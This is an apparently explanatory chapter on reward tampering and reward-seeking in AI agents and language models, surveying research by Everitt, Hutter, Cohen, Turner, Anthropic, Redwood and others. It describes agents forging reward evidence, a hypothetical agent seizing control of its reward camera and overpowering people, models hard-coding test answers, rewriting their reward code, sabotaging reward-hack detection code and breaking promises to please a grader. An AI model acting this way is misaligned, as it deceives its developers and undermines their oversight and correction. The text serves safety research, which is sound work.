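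Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward code to return 10 for everything and then sit in a room where the sensor reads 2. The new code would score this plan at 10 a minute, but the present code scores it at 2, so a robot that judges plans by its present code gains nothing by rewriting. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea of judging plans this way to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for programs that could change any part of their own code.

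The agent's later choices will still follow its later reward function, so an agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep the function it has. In the grid with the backwards rewards, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present function would control all its future choices. It has no incentive to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Designers have to decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

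This reasoning assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't protect the function's inputs, because the robot's current function also returns 10 when the sensor is covered. One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, including covering the sensor. In the grid with fake diamonds, such a function could give a reward only if the agent moves up one square, goes right and then stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

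Hibbard's more practical suggestion is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that has just taped over its lens still believes the floor is dirty, so it gets a low reward. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. A network might represent 90 per cent confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1) and, after more training, as (0.1, 0.9). The same function would then reward the robot for believing the floor is dirty. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it is making progress.

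Under Hibbard's proposal, the sensor reading is evidence about the floor, while the reward function still defines which floors are good. If the owner also cares about scuffed walls and the function ignores them, the robot will measure the wrong thing even if it never tampers with its sensor. Everitt and colleagues accept that preventing tampering does not settle how to specify a good reward function.

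### An agent that forges its evidence

The reward can also be evidence about which states are good. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that pursues an unknown utility function u*, the true worth of each state, and uses rewards to learn what u* is. A judge looks at the state s and issues the reward u*(s). Tampering may change this number, so the agent receives r = d(u*(s)), where d(u*(s)) = u*(s) if there is no tampering. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u and updates it by Bayes' rule, treating r as the reward the judge issued.

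In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can also tamper with its sensor so that it always shows 1.

If the agent loses and the sensor shows 1, only the less likely hypothesis fits. The agent will then be certain that losing is worth 1. It prefers this to a neutral position worth 0, so it loses on purpose and makes the sensor falsely show 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind always values an action at the reward it expects to receive, so it is as prone to wireheading as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

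To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if two of its predictions about reward agree for every state the action might lead to. The agent's model of the world predicts that losing with a fixed sensor will certainly give a reward of 1, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only one-third, so the agent can't take that action. It then has to judge losing by its present beliefs, which make it worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position.

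The agent can still learn from rewards it hasn't tampered with. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, which under most settings involved no tampering. But the theory covers only one action and one reward, and the agent's two sets of predictions have to agree whenever nobody has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving one set from the other, using a few situations where the designers are sure the reward is accurate.

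### Why some rewards have to be trusted

Designers need an assumption of this kind. In 2017, Everitt and several colleagues introduced the corrupt-reward MDP, a model in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward. If any reward may be corrupt, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

For example, the cleaning robot observes a reward of 8 when it cleans and 10 when it covers the sensor. The 8 may be accurate and covering the sensor really worth 0, or the 10 may be accurate and cleaning really worth 0. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, however long it runs, so it risks giving up 10 by cleaning or 8 by covering the sensor.

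The general argument pairs any true reward function with its exact opposite, since both fit the observations if every reward may be corrupt. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, so any policy's losses under the two add up to the largest possible loss, and at least one must be half that amount or more. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring goals from behaviour has the same bound, for much the same reason.

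The owner can break the tie by giving feedback about situations that the robot isn't in, which researchers call decoupled feedback. If the owner says in advance that a covered sensor would be useless, covering the sensor later can't corrupt that answer. Like a second method of measuring Avogadro's constant, the feedback has different weaknesses from the sensor. This helps only if nothing else has corrupted the owner's answer.

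### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its rewards even if they had always been accurate. Cohen and Hutter give a short version of the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

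Every past reward matches both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent's experience can't show which of them future rewards will follow. But the agent can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, and from then on it will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The same ambiguity appears in the earlier *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), where the reward might be the number the operator gives or the number stored in the computer.

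In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
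5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It would win a contest with people who tried to stop it.

Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and, to do well, has to work out what earns points in each one. Critics such as Turner answer that reward can shape a system's habits without the system ever thinking about reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't aim to have as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real people's lives. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a learning program with a model of the world can test its policies on imagined situations. This reply is good for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, but it is much weaker for a system that never observes its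 reward.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. A pessimistic cleaning robot would value cleaning at 8 and covering the sensor at 0, the lower of 10 and 0. It would clean without running a test, even with p at 0.9, as long as it still considered the other hypothesis sufficiently plausible. Like the robots that avoided lava, it would probably also miss good opportunities.

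The third assumption fails for a chess program because "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and the circuit that registers a win. But an agent that needs to understand computers and cameras for its job can add the camera hypothesis with little added complexity.

One interviewer suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such numbers don't count. Cohen answered that if someone pressed a button to mark those rewards as wrong, the camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence with a small change, that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Many such exceptions might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether they do.

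How cheap a test has to be depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the cleaning robot has n minutes left and could learn which hypothesis is right by covering its sensor for one minute. If the reading counts, it keeps the sensor covered and earns 10n. If cleanliness counts, it wastes one minute and earns 8(n − 1). Cleaning the whole time earns 8n. The test is therefore worthwhile if

p > 4 / (n + 4)

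With one minute left, the threshold is 0.8, as before. With an hour left it is about 0.06, and with a day left, below 0.003. A robot that plans far ahead should therefore test even a hypothesis it thinks very unlikely, so one remedy is to make agents short-sighted. Cohen warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still try to break the clock that ends the hour. However, the formula ignores the chance that the owner will notice the tape and switch the robot off.

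Designers could try to make the fifth assumption false by sealing the agent in a room with its operator. The agent could only display text, and its objective would count only rewards received before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but it would gain nothing from what the operator did after leaving. The drawback is that the agent could help people outside only through what that one operator understood and took out of the room.

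The sixth assumption matters because an agent can always make its reward a little more secure. If it is 99.9999 per cent sure of keeping the maximum, it can try to raise that to 99.99999 per cent by guarding the camera against comets and people. This would use energy that people need. One interviewer objected that large groups have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thinks a much more capable agent would succeed. He also thinks other AI systems couldn't be relied on to stop it, because it could offer them maximum reward for standing aside. That offer would tempt only systems that also pursue reward.

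The test itself has a more basic problem. By holding up the paper, the agent learns what determines the number it receives. If the agent pursues that number, it needs to know nothing else. But if it uses the number to learn what its designers want, it learns nothing about them from a reward copied from its own paper. So the test leads to tampering only if the definition view of the pursued goal is already true of the agent.

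Cohen's answer to Turner could also serve as a reply here. By "reward", Cohen means any observation that the agent's program treats as evidence about its goal. An agent can interfere with an observation, but it also needs a reason to do so. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent had such a reason because false evidence would leave it with an easier goal. Whether other agents have one depends on how they learn.

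### Asking the parent with the easier answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out which ways of learning create this incentive. In the paper's example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt the goal recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone with the banker's goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone with the doctor's goal.

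If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the learner's actions affect which goal it expects to end up with. Suppose asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get by asking their father, even though asking her is worse under either goal.

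If the child knows instead that the parents agree but not what they will say, asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled in advance. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. In their notation, μ is the environment, h is everything the learner has done and observed, and η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment. Learning is uninfluenceable if, for every reward function R,

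P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum covers every possible environment μ. What the learner does can change how much it knows about the environment, but not which reward function is correct there.

This is a formal version of realism about measurement, because the right goal doesn't depend on how the learner investigates it. A riggable process is closer to strict operationalism, because asking the mother and asking the father define two different goals, and no further fact makes either answer wrong.

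A learner can also interfere with a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The program can't change the 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process isn't riggable. But it can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

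Armstrong and colleagues tested the family example on a small grid. Money for the banker is on one side of the agent, and a stethoscope for the doctor is on the other. The agent visits a parent by walking to that parent's square, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

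| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

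When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner predicts this answer and avoids hearing it. Until it is told, it gives the banker's goal half weight, so it values the money at about 5.

The comparison depends on the designers' decision that the mother is right. No observation on the grid could have shown this, because the designers decide which fact about the environment counts when they choose η. So they first define the goal as what the mother would say, and the learner can then be right or wrong about it.

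A theorem in the same paper also shows that a process can fit realism formally but not much in substance. Any process that isn't riggable has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, given a large enough set of possible environments. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the correct reward in the equivalent process if both would answer "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Nobody would say that the child had discovered this strange goal, although the expected rewards are the same.

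Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

Armstrong and colleagues admit that this has a drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, perhaps even what counts as "asking" and "a parent". Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that can't influence the answer may still have an incentive to get it sooner, and might interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a genuine correction that it has wrongly judged uninformative.

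When people form their preferences while answering a question, there may be no existing preference to measure. For example, a student might choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. A robot that can supply long shots more easily could ask him only for prices. Its designers could define his goal as what he would choose if nobody had influenced him, but they would be deciding which answer to count rather than discovering what he prefers.

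### Whether a rational agent would fool itself

De Font-Reaulx views reward in human and animal minds as evidence about the agent's goal. He claims that a rational agent that uses reward this way doesn't wirehead, because it would be deliberately creating misleading evidence about that goal. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it.

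A cleaning robot that pursues cleanliness has no reason to tape over its sensor if it knows that doing so would produce a reading of 10 and leave the floor as dirty as before. But this conclusion depends on the robot's model of its sensor as well as on its goal. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent also used reward as evidence and chose by Bayesian calculation, yet it forged a reward because its model of the evidence left out tampering. They note that the agent could simply pursue the judge's real verdict if designers could correctly specify how tampering changes the reward, but they fear that this will usually be too hard.

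A similar problem arises without tampering in de Font-Reaulx's own failure case, where the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. An agent that doesn't know about this bias will seek sugar as much as one that wants only the signal.

The claim about wireheading also doesn't fit well with his other result, that ordinary temporal-difference learning can find the hidden target without Bayesian reasoning. That result requires the signal to be right on average for every kind of step, and the signal is wrong for steps that cover the sensor. Suppose the robot learns this way, moving its estimate halfway towards each reward, and tape sometimes falls over its lens by accident. If each accident produces one reward of 10 and nothing afterwards, the robot's estimate of the value of covering the lens rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. After three accidents, this estimate is higher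 than the value of cleaning, which is 8, so the robot will start covering its lens on purpose, even if its designers describe its target as a clean floor.

Everitt and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to tell such robots apart. Under certain assumptions, an agent that learns about a goal it can't influence has reason to interfere with its evidence only to make that evidence more informative. An owner could test a robot by taping over its lens and leaving the tape within its reach. A robot that pursues cleanliness and understands its sensor should peel the tape off, because it can't find the dust with the lens covered, while one that pursues the reading should leave the tape on unless it expects the owner to check.

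## What trained models come to pursue

A third robot might leave the tape over its lens and keep driving up and down the floor, because the rewards it received during training taught it to do that. It doesn't pursue the sensor reading or use it to find out about anything else.

*Reward is not the optimization target* defends a third position, that reward is a means of changing the trained system's parameters. Reward need not be a goal for that system or evidence about one.

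### How a reward changes a network

Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. They adjust a network's parameters, θ, after an action. The simplest version of the rule is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, and the term with ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. As before, α is the learning rate. R is the reward that followed, usually minus an average.

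Suppose the cleaning robot has a single parameter, h. The robot sweeps with probability 1 / (1 + e^−h) and otherwise waits. When h is 0, it sweeps half the time. If it sweeps and the reward is 1 above average, the rule with α = 0.4 adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 to h, and the robot then sweeps 55 per cent of the time. The reward only determines how much h changes. The robot never reads the reward, and h doesn't record that a reward caused the change.

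A reward also has no effect until the system does what earns it. Covering the lens might bring a reward of 10 every minute, but if the robot never covers its lens in training, that reward doesn't affect what it learns. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy assume much more thorough exploration. Turner remarks that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug found there.

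### The button and the rubbish

In Turner's main example, someone trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button to reward it when it does. The AI's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". Later the AI learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should press the button. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training hasn't made it want that. If it wants rubbish put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would make it care about buttons.

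Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always comes with reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that head for red objects.

Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods and excludes programs that explicitly search for the plan with the highest reward. The claim concerns what an agent mainly wants, and Turner still expects capable agents to care about reward a little. The essay uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

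The essay also advises designers to treat a reward function as a schedule for strengthening certain computations, not as a statement of how good each outcome is. Designers can still ask whether a reward measures what they want, but this view also leads them to ask what the reward will do to the network.

### The best reward for a limited learner

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the designer's measure of success from the reward that the agent learns from. They searched for the reward function that made a learning agent most successful by the designer's measure. In one simulation, success was measured only by how much of the time the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward function they found depended on thirst as well as hunger.

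The office robot from the earlier discussion of reward shaping shows why this can happen. Suppose the robot can look only one step ahead. Under the original rewards, leaving the building directly earns 5 and going to the mailroom earns 0, so the robot leaves directly. Under the shaped rewards, leaving directly earns 3 and going to the mailroom earns 7, so it goes to the mailroom and then leaves with the post, an outcome worth 9 under the original rewards.

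The shaped rewards are therefore better for training this robot, although each one alone suggests the wrong job. A defender of the definition view can answer that both sets define the same goal because they make the same route best. But Singh, Lewis and Barto did not limit their search to changes that keep the same best policy. A designer has good reason to use a reward that helps a limited learner do better, even if it would mislead an unlimited one, and using it doesn't change the goal.

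### Would reward-seekers win in the end?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that training should favour reward-seeking over time. Once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever will probably earn reward tends to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Training would produce a system that tries to complete the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches might be enough to favour reward-seeking if they are always present. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like.

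Steven Byrnes defended a softer version of Turner's claim, arguing that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Early in training, reward and task completion go together, so the agent may come to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task, and later understands how training would change it, it may avoid experiences that would teach it to want something else. In a human example from *Reward Function Design*, some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward function to match what they already value.

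Christiano's argument is stronger for systems that train for a long time on imperfect rewards and are good at finding the imperfections, while Byrnes's is stronger for systems that settle on a goal early and can then influence their own training. Researchers can't tell from either argument which description fits existing models, so they have to study the models themselves.

### Does reward hacking refute Turner?

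Language models often cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into their code. Some people took this as proof that the models were pursuing reward. Turner replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" can mean either finding an unintended solution that satisfies the specification or pursuing the reward signal itself, for instance by searching for the input that maximizes a reward model's score. Turner's thesis concerned pursuit of the reward signal, while nearly all the observed cases are unintended solutions.

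A model that hard-codes the expected answers to tests might want to pass them, or it might just have a habit that training strengthened. This distinction is only somewhat reassuring, because a model that wants to pass tests by any means is still not pursuing what its developers intended.

An older experiment looked at the second kind directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from political flattery to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model rewrote that code in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues found it worrying that this happened at all, since nobody had trained the model to do it. Turner cites the result as support because the model nearly always left the code alone. Both readings are fair, since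 gaming some tasks made the model slightly more willing to tamper, but a high reward was evidently not its main aim.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in which the model could tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to. We would expect this from the update rule, because tampering becomes common when a model tries it during training and earns reward for it, whether or not the model has any general desire for reward.

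Turner also conceded a mistake in the original reasoning, which held that a system would learn about reward too late for training to strengthen thoughts about it, just as children come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. Language models have read about rewards and reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't think reinforcement learning will produce it spontaneously.

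### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning can't establish what it pursues, because "To get a high reward, I should do X" could express a goal or just a belief about what the task requires. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about their grader (the automated process that scores their work) and observed what the models did.

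Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code. If the model sides with its grader, the first copy should use the compact style more than the second.

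The documents had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with someone else's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt didn't work well either, because models suspected a test. One model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward it.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints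 sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed little over the run.

They also tested whether the model would break a promise, which is more serious than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turned out to require that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which accounts for percentages near 0 or 100 having little room to move.

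| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned from any documents as it did in the 87 per cent condition, so nearly all of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only the model that had learned from those documents would have thought it honest, although it was acting against what it had learned about its developers' wishes.

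This result also counts against the evidence view for the late checkpoint, which mostly followed the grader's preferences even after it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite. A model that treated those preferences as evidence of what its developers wanted should have ignored them by then.

The model may not pursue reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, even if it tries to satisfy graders only to protect some other aim. They also didn't test whether it would take control of the reward signal itself. Still, Turner's original account, in which the system never reasons about reward, fits this checkpoint poorly.

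Training on reward hacking strengthened the tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on short Python tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style of list-building rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

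The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward, or the documents may not have affected its behaviour enough to show the effect, which Højmark and colleagues say could explain any negative result on a new model. Either way, the o3 results are not enough to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

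### The same hack under two descriptions

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces the procedure outside Anthropic, with published code and model checkpoints.

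MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training, changing only the prompt, which now told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The same cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the description should have made no difference if the reward function alone determined what a model pursues. The description may have mattered because training strengthens an action in a particular state, and the prompt is part of that state. If the prompt gives permission to exploit tests, the model learns to exploit them when someone says it may. Without that permission, the model learns to do something it has strong reason to think its developers would object to, which can lead it to do other things they would object to.

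Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting only partly solves the problem and can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. It also requires developers to know roughly what kind of cheating to permit.

### Correct rewards, unintended lessons

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In a well-known example, which Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. The reward was a valid measure of coin collecting, but in training an agent that aimed for the coin and one that aimed to go right would both have earned it.

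Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar effect in a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not these matched the hint. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. After 100 updates on a total of 1,600 questions, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

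To explain this, they use an equation that the geneticist George Price developed to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as following the hint, and 0 if not. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off from the prompt and the answer, the change in how common it is, ΔT, is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

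The covariance is positive if the answers that became more likely tended to have the trait, even if the trait isn't part of the reward's definition.

Suppose a model that can't do the arithmetic follows the hint half the time and otherwise picks one of the three other options at random. If 75 per cent of hints are right, it answers correctly 75 per cent of the time when it follows the hint and about 8 per cent of the time when it doesn't. An update that makes every correct answer 20 per cent more likely, and wrong answers correspondingly less likely, raises the share of answers that follow the hint from 50 to about 56 per cent. For this model, such updates increase hint-following whenever more than a quarter of hints are right.

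Following hints was the most rewarding behaviour that a limited learner could easily reach, though a model that did the arithmetic perfectly would have received more reward. Calling it the model's goal may overstate it, since a habit of copying would look the same. But a developer who checked the rewards would have found no mistakes in them.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues prompted a model to cheat on coding tests and discarded every answer that cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, without the prompt that encouraged cheating. The model cheated more than it had before this training. The reasoning in the honest answers often dwelt on the tests and how to get past them, and training had strengthened this reasoning too.

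The model learned by imitating selected answers rather than through reinforcement learning, so the result may not transfer exactly to reinforcement learning. The selection still worked like a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. These labels graded every answer correctly but did not reflect the reasons behind it.

Even if rewards also depended on a model's reasoning, they could only be based on what the model did and wrote in training. Byrnes points out that when rewards are based on outward behaviour, punishing an AI for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. If developers catch every lie in training, the rewards are accurate, but an AI that dislikes lying gets the same reward as one that dislikes getting caught. The two will behave differently only when they can lie without getting caught.

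### Varied training

Varied training, such as putting the coin in different places, removes narrow habits like always running right. But it may favour reward-seeking, because trying to please the grader works in every training environment that has a grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a toy model, where enough variety makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Turner had mentioned the possibility in 2022, noting that training on either mazes or sonnets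 could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only training on mazes strengthens skill at mazes.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earned a reward in that round. Each kind of task has its own habit, which starts with a weight of 1 and works only on that kind of task. Reward-seeking starts at 0.001 but works on every task.

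| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,049 |

With the same amount of training, reward-seeking remains a thousand times weaker than the habit when there is one kind of task, but it becomes equally strong when there are two and much stronger when there are ten.

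Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that do as well as possible in training, and suggests that techniques such as inoculation prompting can help good motivations do nearly as well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles what these motivations would produce, but is still somewhat incoherent. So a model may have elements of several motivations, and which one guides it may depend on the task.

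A model that tries to do what its developers intended also has a strategy for every kind of task. Suppose this strategy starts the calculation with the same weight as reward-seeking. If the rewards are wrong in 5 of the 20 rounds, so that only the reward-seeking strategy earns them, the intended strategy misses five doublings and ends up with 1/32 of reward-seeking's weight. Making the reward more valid reduces this disadvantage. If the rewards are right in every round, both weights double 20 times and stay equal.
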